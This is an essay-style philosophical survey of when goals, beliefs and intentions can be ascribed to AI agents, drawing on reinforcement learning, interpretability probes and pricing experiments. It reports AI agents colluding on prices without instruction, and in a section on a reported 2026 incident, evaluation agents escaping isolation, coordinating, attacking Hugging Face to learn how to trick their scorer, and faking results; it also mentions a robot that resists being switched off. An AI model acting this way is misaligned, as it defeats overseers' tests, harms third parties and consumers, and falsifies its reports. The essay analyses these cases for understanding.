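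In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer. The system acts, receives a reward, finds itself in a new situation and has to work out which of its earlier moves deserve the credit. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward will follow from each move in each situation, and corrects it after every move by a share of the error

*R* + γ × *Q*(best next move) − *Q*(this move),

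where *R* is the immediate reward and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose Red can drop a crate into a nearby bin for a reward of 1, or enter a long corridor, which earns nothing, and shelve the crate at the far end for a reward of 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and Red corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time Red happens to shelve a crate, its estimate for that move rises to 5. The next time it enters the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for entering rises to 2.25. The estimate for the bin can never rise above 1. Red now prefers the corridor, although entering it has never earned anything directly, and the explanation is that the corridor leads to the shelf.

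By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, even if its text seems purposeful, because its predictions during training did not affect the text it was given next. A developer could then give the same model a goal by rewarding it for completing long tasks in which each step affects the next.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to the idea that effects alone create functions. For example, a leaking gas hose may go unrepaired because the fumes poison whoever comes to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin avoids such cases by limiting the claim to selection and learning, which can build complicated features that reliably produce their effects.

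A harder objection concerns copies. Suppose an engineer uses supervised learning to train a second robot to copy Red's policy exactly. On Butlin's account, only Red has a goal, because the copy's training did not depend on where its moves led. He also denies goals to a robot that a programmer has hand-coded to drive efficiently through a maze. Someone on the warehouse floor would predict all of these machines in the same way, and would be right just as often.

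Butlin replies that we can't tell agents from other systems by what happens inside them when they act. Neither AlexNet nor DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, does much reasoning before it responds, but the two respond as they do for very different reasons. This is a good argument that a system's history helps explain why it behaves as it does, but it gives the person on the warehouse floor no reason to stop using the copy's goal to predict what it will do. Butlin says he is describing the standards that apply to an agent's actions, not what it is for someone to have a goal in mind.

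### Goals from people

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, which she takes from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). A minimal agent is distinct from its environment and acts in it by itself, according to a goal or norm. For an animal, the norm might be survival and reproduction. For an AI system, Popa argues, the norm comes from the people who designed it to solve some problem of theirs. Any goals the system sets along the way are sub-goals that serve the one its designers chose. Popa concludes that the main goal and the moral responsibility for what happens both belong to people.

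Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. Its code shows how it does this, but to understand why, we have to know that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa also considers a learning toy robot that runs around a flat and injures a child. The robot was pursuing its intended goal of entertaining, but it broke another norm that its designers should have built in.

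One could object that Popa moves too quickly from where a goal came from to whose it is. A courier delivers a parcel because her employer told her to, and delivering it is still her goal. Popa would answer that the courier can also set goals of her own, whereas an AI system can set only sub-goals. So Popa's argument depends on the claim that whatever such a system pursues serves something people wanted. The claim is false if a system pursues an outcome that nobody wanted and that doesn't help bring about anything people did want.

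### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such a system on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward by getting the coin, which in training always lay at the far right of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in other places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin.

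If the designer's purpose determines the agent's goal, the goal was to get the coin and the agent failed. Popa could say this and add, correctly, that the training needed improvement. But this doesn't help anyone predict the next run, and running to the wall is hardly a sub-goal of getting a coin the agent has already passed. No user had given this agent an instruction. If someone had typed "get the coin" to a language-model agent that behaved like this, we would have another reason to call the run a failure but still no explanation of it.

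It is less clear what training selected for. Butlin ties goals to reward, and the reward came from the coin, so on a natural reading of his account the agent was after the coin and had learned a poor way to get it. But every successful training run ended at both the coin and the wall, so nothing in the training favoured one over the other. Frogs present a similar case, since they snap at small dark moving things. Snapping evolved because those things were usually flies, and philosophers have long argued about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots.

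The goal of reaching the right-hand end predicts where the agent will run, and it passes Csibra and Gergely's efficiency test. The training history is still useful evidence. When the experimenters moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Anyone who had inspected the original levels could have seen that they were consistent with two goals and guessed that the agent might pursue the wrong one.

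### One goal for two robots

When there are several agents, a goal may come from something they share. In the shelf case, Red and Blue receive the same payoff, and the goal of clearing as many shelves as possible explains both movements. Red goes north and Blue goes south because each goes where the other is not. An observer can apply the efficiency condition to the two movements together, since no other pair would clear more shelves.

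The goal doesn't determine which robot goes where, because they would also clear two shelves if they swapped ends. If each robot picked an end at random, half the time they would choose the same end and clear only one shelf, so they would clear 1.5 on average. To explain why Red in particular went north, the observer has to add whatever determined who went where, such as Blue setting off first. One shared goal explains everyone's actions when all the agents rank the outcomes the same way, each does what is best given what the others do, and something keeps them from getting in each other's way.

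Two agents can have the same kind of goal without sharing a goal. In the solo case, Red and Blue each have the goal of clearing the shelves in their own half of the building, so if Blue breaks down, Red has no reason to do anything differently.

In *Joint Action and Development* (2012), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed a fairly undemanding account of what has to be added. Roughly, two agents share a goal if each acts towards the same outcome, expects the other to do so too, and expects the outcome to result from both their actions. An engineer could check for something like this in a robot. If Red's software forecasts that Blue will clear the south end and plans around that, Red has the relevant expectation, at least in a thin sense.

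Michael Bratman sets stricter conditions in *Shared Intention* (1993). Each person must intend that they do the thing together, by way of the other's intention and of plans that fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. In one of his examples, two gangsters each intend that they go to New York together, but each plans to do it by throwing the other into the boot of a car. They have the same aim, but they aren't acting together. Under Bratman's conditions, Red's plan would have to fit with Blue's way of doing its part, so pushing Blue to the south end wouldn't count as acting together.

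Butterfill and Bratman both attribute the goal to the group's members, but Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have attitudes of its own. Suppose a third robot, Green, joins the fleet, which decides by voting and should go to the loading bay if a lorry has arrived and the floor there is dry.

| | Has the lorry arrived? | Is the floor dry? | Should we go? |
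| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue | Yes | No | No |
| Green | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each robot's are consistent. The fleet can avoid this by voting only on the lorry and the floor and drawing the conclusion from those two results. It will then go to the bay, although two of the three robots think it shouldn't. List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it reliably forms consistent judgements and aims in some such way and acts on them. An observer can then explain what the group does by a goal that few of its members would have chosen.

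### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers who compete on price normally undercut one another, which keeps prices down. When researchers let pricing programs compete, prices sometimes settle above the competitive level, as if the programs had agreed to keep them there. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), concern about this dates from around 2015 and became a heated topic with Calvano and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

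Calvano and colleagues gave each seller in a simulated market a Q-learning program. The programs saw the latest prices but could not send messages, and each earned reward only for its own profit. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit the sellers could have made by setting prices jointly. The experimenters then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices rose again.

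Each program's aim of increasing its own profit is enough to explain the high prices, so we don't need to attribute to the programs a common aim of keeping prices high. In the standard two-seller version of this market, each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit is about 1.92. We can use the demand equation to work out what a seller earns per hundred potential customers in one round.

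| What the sellers do | The seller's profit |
| --- | --- |
| Both charge the competitive price | 22.3 |
| Both charge the jointly best price | 33.7 |
| The seller undercuts while the other stays at the jointly best price | 41.2 |

Undercutting is more profitable in a single round, but over many rounds its value depends on how the other seller reacts. Suppose a seller gives each round 0.95 times the weight of the one before. Keeping the price high forever is worth 33.7 / 0.05 = 674. If the other seller would respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price from then on, undercutting is worth 41.2 + 0.95 × 22.3 / 0.05, or about 465. A seller that cares only about its own profit will therefore keep its price high. With a weight below about 0.4, it would undercut because the later losses would matter too little. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers that differ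 in patience. In that model, the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting, and high prices become harder to sustain.

The two programs needn't act towards any common outcome, so on Butterfill's account they needn't share a goal. An observer who sees only the prices of two identical sellers can't tell whether they share one, because a team maximising joint profit would charge those same prices. To find out, she could raise one seller's costs. A team would shift sales to the lower-cost seller even if the other got nothing in return, but a seller pursuing only its own profit would refuse to give up sales for nothing.

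Language models raise the question again because they can already reason about competitors when they enter the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who asked whether such agents reach high prices when nobody has told them to collude. They ran GPT-4 agents against each other for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise their own long-run profit, and prices settled above the competitive level. When the agents were reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods, prices fell, but not all the way to the competitive level. The agents' written plans mentioned the risk of a price war, which would also worry a purely selfish seller.

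Some of this behaviour looks much like Red and Blue's in the shelf case. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models sold several products and, without communicating, divided the market so that each specialised. A firm can leave a product to its rival simply because the other product is more profitable, even if the result looks like a division of labour from the outside.

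Asking the models about their intentions is of limited help. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found no link between how collusively a model priced and how faithfully it described its reasoning. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, so a shared aim is plausible in its case.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

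In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw, and an automatic scorer would decide whether it had passed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

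*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) ascribes a motive to the agents. It says the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain credentials and equipment for the group. The circumstances also fit the main motive, because an answer key is of little use for a task with no answer. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in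 the intended way, and many of the agents were already confident that theirs was one of them.

Neither the designers' purpose nor the user's instruction explains this. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities, and the instructions allowed only the specified flaw. Tricking the scorer would have spoiled the measurement, so it can't be a sub-goal of measuring those abilities. Popa's claim that AI systems set only sub-goals therefore looks too strong here. She could call the episode a malfunction, but that wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents organised themselves around the same project for days.

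Training may explain more. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Before it began, METR had called for inquiries that would cover this. One of the questions for those inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was whether specific reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

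The remaining possibility is that the objective belongs to the team. A general way to trick the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so much of the cooperation could have come from parallel goals, as it does among the pricing programs. But some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others, which is evidence of more than parallel goals. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found this focus on collective effort over individual goals one of the most striking parts of the report.

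The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, and told one of them that it had no score to lose because it had already seen an answer that would disqualify it. Helping would not change such an agent's score, so we still need some other goal to explain why it agreed. It may have wanted the group to succeed, or it may have taken another agent's message as an instruction, much as it would a user's. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let the others talk it into an experiment that would make it fail. That sounds more like obedience than a shared intention in Bratman's sense.

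The agents clearly met Butterfill's conditions in many cases, since they wrote about what the others were doing and what they would achieve together. They had rules for holding and vetoing work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It is much more doubtful that the group was an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because the agents sometimes came into conflict and the leading coordinator had an additional aim in the attack that most of the others don't seem to have shared. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong also quotes an agent that decided not to take part and described another agent's activity as malicious.

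All of this depends on evidence that the investigators treat with caution. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not have read the transcripts unaided, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind the other 95%. Some activity was missing from the records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained results agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. Agents' stated reasons may also differ from the causes of what they did. It is therefore safer to say that learning about the scorer was the reason agents gave most often than to say that it was why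 they attacked.

If the stated reasons were the real ones, the attack was also based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the scorer would check. They did not submit them because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Given the actual facts, the goal of passing gave them no reason to study the scorer, let alone to attack another company to do it, so an explanation of why they did has to include what they believed.

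## Mentalistic accounts: each agent's own beliefs and desires

Teleological explanations bring in beliefs only when an agent gets something wrong, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Mentalistic accounts bring them in every time. On these accounts, anyone who says that Red turned east in order to reach the dock makes three claims:

1. Red desires to reach the dock.
2. Red believes that turning east will take it there.
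3. This desire and this belief together cause the turn.

Red's goal is the content of its desire, here that Red reaches the dock. The belief and the desire both have to be Red's own. The manufacturer may have built Red to recharge, and the warehouse may be better off when it does, but Red doesn't have the goal unless it has the desire.

### Reasons as causes

The claim about causes comes from Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. In one of its examples, a man comes home and flips a switch to turn on the light, which also alerts a prowler. His reason for flipping the switch is his desire to have the light on, together with his belief that flipping the switch will turn it on. He has no reason to alert the prowler, because he doesn't know anyone is there.

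Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason makes sense of an action without causing it. Davidson objected that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Red turns east while low on charge and carrying a crate, and both the dock and the crate's shelf are to the east. Both goals make sense of the turn, and both pass Csibra and Gergely's efficiency test. If Red turned to recharge and not to deliver the crate, something must make that true. Davidson's answer is that the desire to recharge caused the turn and the desire to deliver did not.

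Davidson later pointed out that the desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. For an action to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that is.

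Theory theory holds that people explain one another's behavior with a rough theory of how beliefs and desires cause it, and some philosophers use that theory to define beliefs and desires. On this view, a robot's desire to recharge is whatever state tends to be produced by a low battery and, combined with a belief about where the dock is, tends to send the robot there. This is a form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, so a computer's state could count as a mental state.

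*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies functionalism to language agents, which store some of their representations as ordinary sentences. Designers intend these sentences to play the roles that everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires, so functionalists who rely on everyday psychology would more or less directly count them as beliefs and desires. Functionalists who take the roles from scientific psychology might not, because language agents differ so much from humans internally.

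### Beliefs and desires written into software

Programmers can also build an agent around these states. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes belief-desire-intention software, in which the agent explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions, and uses its beliefs to select intentions that will satisfy its desires. A version of Red built this way might hold three lists when its battery runs low.

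| List | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Battery at 12%; dock to the east; dock working |
| Desires | Recharge; deliver crate 14 |
| Intentions | Drive to the dock by the east lane |

The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, picks a desire it can satisfy, adopts a plan, and carries out the next step. It keeps an intention until the intention is fulfilled or the program's beliefs rule out success, which separates intentions from desires. If crate 14 becomes slightly more urgent while Red is halfway to the dock, Red can keep going without reconsidering all its options.

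An engineer who can read the lists knows why Red turned east. If a technician has switched the dock off, the engineer also knows why Red goes there anyway, because the list of beliefs still contains "dock working". The lists' labels are not evidence that Red has beliefs and desires, since Red would behave the same way if a programmer renamed the list of desires "list 2". But if the engineer changes "dock to the east" to "dock to the west" and Red turns west, she has good evidence that the entry functions as a belief.

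Most current agents have no such lists. A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a goal such as "recharge". In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues point out that belief-desire-intention frameworks do not combine easily with statistical learning and usually leave intention undefined.

### What would make the attribution true

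Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, works on some software until all the tests pass. Philosophers disagree about what would make it true that the agent wants the tests to pass.

| View | The agent wants the tests to pass if |
| --- | --- |
| Representational | it has an internal state that represents the tests passing and plays the causal role of a desire |
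| Dispositional | it tends to act in ways that would make the tests pass if its beliefs were true |
| Interpretationist | the best explanation of its behaviour as a whole includes that desire |

Fodor's representational view fits Davidson's claim about causes most directly, because it requires a particular state that can cause the action. But Davidson, like Dennett, was an interpretationist. He thought that reasons cause actions, but also that what a person believes and wants depends on the best interpretation of everything they say and do. So someone can accept that desires are causes without expecting to find a separate mechanism for each one.

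Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the representational and interpretationist views to language models. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but think it remains open whether those representations guide action as beliefs and desires do. For an interpretationist, the best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan.

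Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goals. Each session starts afresh, so the agent does not build up a stable set of beliefs. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape what it does, and no clear ranking of goals unifies these influences.

The user's role in setting the goal is the weakest of these reasons, because a courier's goal also comes from her employer and is still hers. The blank slate matters less than it seems to, because an agent can have beliefs that last only an afternoon, and a developer can give it notes that outlast the session. The lack of a clear ranking is a bigger problem for both dispositional and interpretationist views. If a small change in a prompt's wording makes an agent pursue something else, it is hard to say what the agent tends to do or which desire explains its behaviour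 as a whole.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no desires about the poem another wrote yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. The first reply is more useful for predicting a model's behaviour because it gives each session a definite goal, whereas "pleasing the user" fits almost anything a model might do in response to a request.

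Some apparent instability may come from changing beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model takes to be true. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest both times. Similarly, Red would go to different docks on two days if someone edited its map overnight.

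### Is the agent only playing a part?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argue that a chatbot has no beliefs or goals of its own. They distinguish the simulator, meaning the language model and the procedure for choosing its next word, from the characters it can produce. A character can seem to have goals if the model plays it convincingly, but the only thing behind the character is the simulator, which does not have even simulated goals. If they are right, saying that an agent wants the tests to pass is like saying that the actor playing Macbeth wants the crown.

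The comparison with actors also shows where the objection is weaker. An actor who robs a bank in a film gives the money back, because her own beliefs and desires limit what she does in the role. On Shanahan's account the simulator has no beliefs or desires, so nothing similar would stop a model playing a thief from emptying a real bank account it can access. The 2023 paper acknowledges that once role play can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to seem "a little moot". Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) cites the earlier paper as offering a way to keep using human terms, provided we understand them as describing a role.

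The objection therefore mostly doesn't matter for prediction, which should be based on the character's goals. But to explain the action causally, we still have to say whose desire caused it. If some state inside the model represents the character's wish and drives the model's behavior, that state plays much of the role of a desire. Such a desire may disappear when the prompt changes, but desires can be temporary.

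Researchers who try to detect deception need to distinguish intent from habit. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that follows instructions to play a liar intends to deceive anyone. They suggest varying the situation to find out. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays outside may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

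In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a related doubt, that language models only pass on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. They defend this idea even for much of the new text that models produce, because this text can inherit its meaning from human text. But they also find a problem. Suppose a model invents a name for an object that nobody has written about and uses the name consistently. The name can't have inherited its reference from an earlier writer, so one might say that the model intends to refer to the object.

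### Intending an outcome

We can test whether someone intends an outcome by asking what they would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues use this test to define intention. In their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome.

In the simplest example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow. Suppose growth is worth 10 to Alice and the effort of watering is worth −1, so watering is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her. She also spills some water on the floor, which she doesn't care about either way. To test which outcomes she intends, we guarantee one at a time and check whether not watering becomes at least as good as watering.

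| What we guarantee if Alice does not water | Value of not watering | Value of watering | Did she intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plants grow | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The floor gets wet | 0 | 9 | No |

The definition also covers means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

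For actions with several reasons, they allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would be enough. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes. If each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs her 5, donating is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 3, which is still less than donating. If two were guaranteed, it would be worth 6, which is more. Any two benefits are therefore enough, and since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend this, because adding it to a set never helps to make the set sufficient. A final refinement limits intended outcomes to the circumstances in which the agent's action makes the difference, which excludes lucky accidents.

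We can use the definition to ask what Red intends when it cuts across Blue's path to the dock. With the earlier utilities, cutting across is worth 9 to Red and waiting is worth 4.

- Suppose Blue is certain to stay out of the dock even if Red waits. Red can then drive up safely and start charging a few seconds later, which might be worth 9.5. Waiting is now at least as good, so Red intends to keep Blue out of the dock.
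- Suppose instead that Blue uses the dock but a fault is certain to drain its battery by evening. Waiting is still worth only 4 to Red, so Red does not intend Blue to end the day with a flat battery.

Red therefore intends to get in Blue's way but not to harm it. We could not learn this from a teleological explanation that mentions only the goal of charging.

Intention depends on how the agent sees the situation. When Red drives to a dead dock, it intends to charge there, even though it can't. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend this death, because he doesn't believe that the pedestrian is his uncle. The definition is less help with the climber, who never decides to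 let go.

The definition has two versions, one for the agent's own model of the world and one for its observable behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. Alice might water her plants every Sunday from habit, even after a week of rain, and a behavioural test would then wrongly suggest that she never cared whether they grew. Applying the definition also requires knowing what counts as "just as good" for the agent. An observer who doesn't already know the agent's utilities must infer them from its behaviour or look for them inside the system.

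### Reading a model's states

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a "thought logging" system that would take the facts about the algorithm an AI system is running and list what the system believes, desires and intends from moment to moment. In Red's case, one line of the log might record a belief that the dock is to the east and another a desire to charge. Chalmers notes that we can do this for people only in a limited way, based largely on their behaviour.

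Researchers have obtained parts of such a log for language models, usually with a probe. A probe is a small program that learns to guess some fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. A probe could tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

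This doesn't show that Othello-GPT represents the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from it. Even if the activations do contain the board, Othello-GPT might not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that researchers can check by editing the activations. If they change a white disc to a black one in the model's apparent representation of the board, and the model then predicts moves that fit the altered board, it must be using that representation. Othello-GPT passed this test. But it has only something like beliefs about the board, and no experiment has shown that it wants to win.

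In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness itself. They began with small artificial worlds of ten states, picking some policies at random and computing others as the best policy for a randomly chosen reward. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a given policy was computed from a reward, and scored the policy *p* / (1 − *p*). A policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4. High-scoring policies tended to keep their options open and seldom stayed in one place.

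To extend this to language models, they trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one random token in each text, to imitate a distant, rare reward. A classifier trained on the activations then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems, placing those with feedback on one token highest, those with feedback on ten tokens in the middle and those with feedback on every token lowest.

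The link to goals is weak, though. A rare reward makes an agent in a small world plan ahead because reaching the reward takes several steps. A model can't take steps towards a random token in a text that somebody else wrote. The classifier seems to have recognised how the developers had trained the models, which is a real achievement but provides little evidence of what the models want.

### A map and a plan inside a language model

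The best evidence so far comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid written out as text, with walls and a goal square, and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned about a move, and trained probes to predict from them what was in each square.

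A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest on the 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting maps were blurred, in that the probe rarely missed the goal but also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Still, its top prediction for the position of the goal or the agent was less than two squares off on average. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, this probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

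The researchers could then compare the agent's moves with its decoded beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Like Red's trips to the dead dock, these moves look like sensible actions based on a mistaken belief.

But averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of all moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. A pure teleologist, who ignores the agent's beliefs and looks at the facts, would have predicted the moves slightly better than someone using the decoded map. The researchers suggest that picking the single most likely square discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but a move also fits a wider set of positions more easily.

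The probes also learned from the real grids, which makes errors in the decoded maps hard to interpret. When a map shows the goal in the wrong place, the model may be mistaken or the probe may have misread the model. The 58% figure suggests that at least some of the mistakes are the model's.

Editing the activations gave weaker results than in Othello-GPT. Replacing them with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else changed the model's moves only when it was done in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. This matters on Davidson's view, because it leaves open whether the states that the probes found cause the moves.

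The researchers did not probe for a desire either. The decoded map shows where the model takes the goal square to be, but a model could represent that square just as clearly while trying to avoid it. The plan is closer to an intention, but it records what the agent is about to do and not why. In one set of grids, the researchers included a key but no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent may have wanted the key or wrongly believed that it would need it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with both explanations.

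### The same goal in different machinery

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes could find goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. (Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, whereas activations change with every input.) Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

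For example, suppose a network passes a number through two hidden units and adds up the results. If the weights into the units are 2 and 3, and the weights out are 4 and −1, the network multiplies its input by 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5. If the weights in are 1 and 1, and the weights out are 2 and 3, it also multiplies by 5. The weights are different, but multiplying along each path and adding the results shows that the networks do the same thing. The weights therefore contain this information in a form that a classifier might miss. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the limits of their classifier could explain their result. Their networks also learned only to sort points, so by Butlin's standard the networks had functions but no goals.

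Multiple realisability makes it harder to build one probe that works for every system, and Red's engineer may have to build a new one after each round of training. But it doesn't count against Red having desires, because functionalists define a desire by its role and so expect different machines to realise the same desire in different ways. It is a bigger problem for a representational view that requires a separate symbol for each goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brains track progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly. If that is right, a mouse can make progress towards a goal that no single state in its brain represents.

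The content of a desire may also depend on things outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Their other example is an astronaut heading for the Evening Star, which is Venus, whether or not she knows it. A probe might detect "yellow" in the mouse and "Evening Star" in the astronaut, but not "cheese" or "Venus".

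A mentalist can reply that these are the right answers. The mouse desires something yellow, and will follow a yellow ball if we replace the cheese with one. This reply works less well for Red. Suppose Red's memory contains the target coordinates (14, 3). They stand for the dock only because the dock is there and Red's map describes this warehouse. In another building, the same internal state would be about a shelf or a wall. Chalmers allows for this by letting a thought logger use relevant facts about the environment as well as the algorithm. A mentalist can therefore hold that desires are states of the agent while accepting that we sometimes have to examine its environment to find out what they are about.

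### Back to the fork

Red's turn into the east lane fitted both a wish to reach a dock in the east and a wish to avoid a dock in the west. On the mentalistic account, at most one of these explanations is right. If Red keeps lists of beliefs and desires, an engineer can read them to find out which, if either, is right.

Suppose that Red runs on a trained network instead. The engineer finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever the dock is to the east, and labels it "dock to the east". Red turns east when the pattern is present, so she concludes that Red wants to reach the dock. But she could also have labelled the pattern "dock to the west" and concluded that Red wants to avoid the dock. Editing the pattern won't help her choose between the labels, because under either one she would expect Red to turn the other way. She chose her label by assuming that Red is usually right about where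 the dock is, which applies Dennett's rule of attributing true beliefs by default to Red's internal states.

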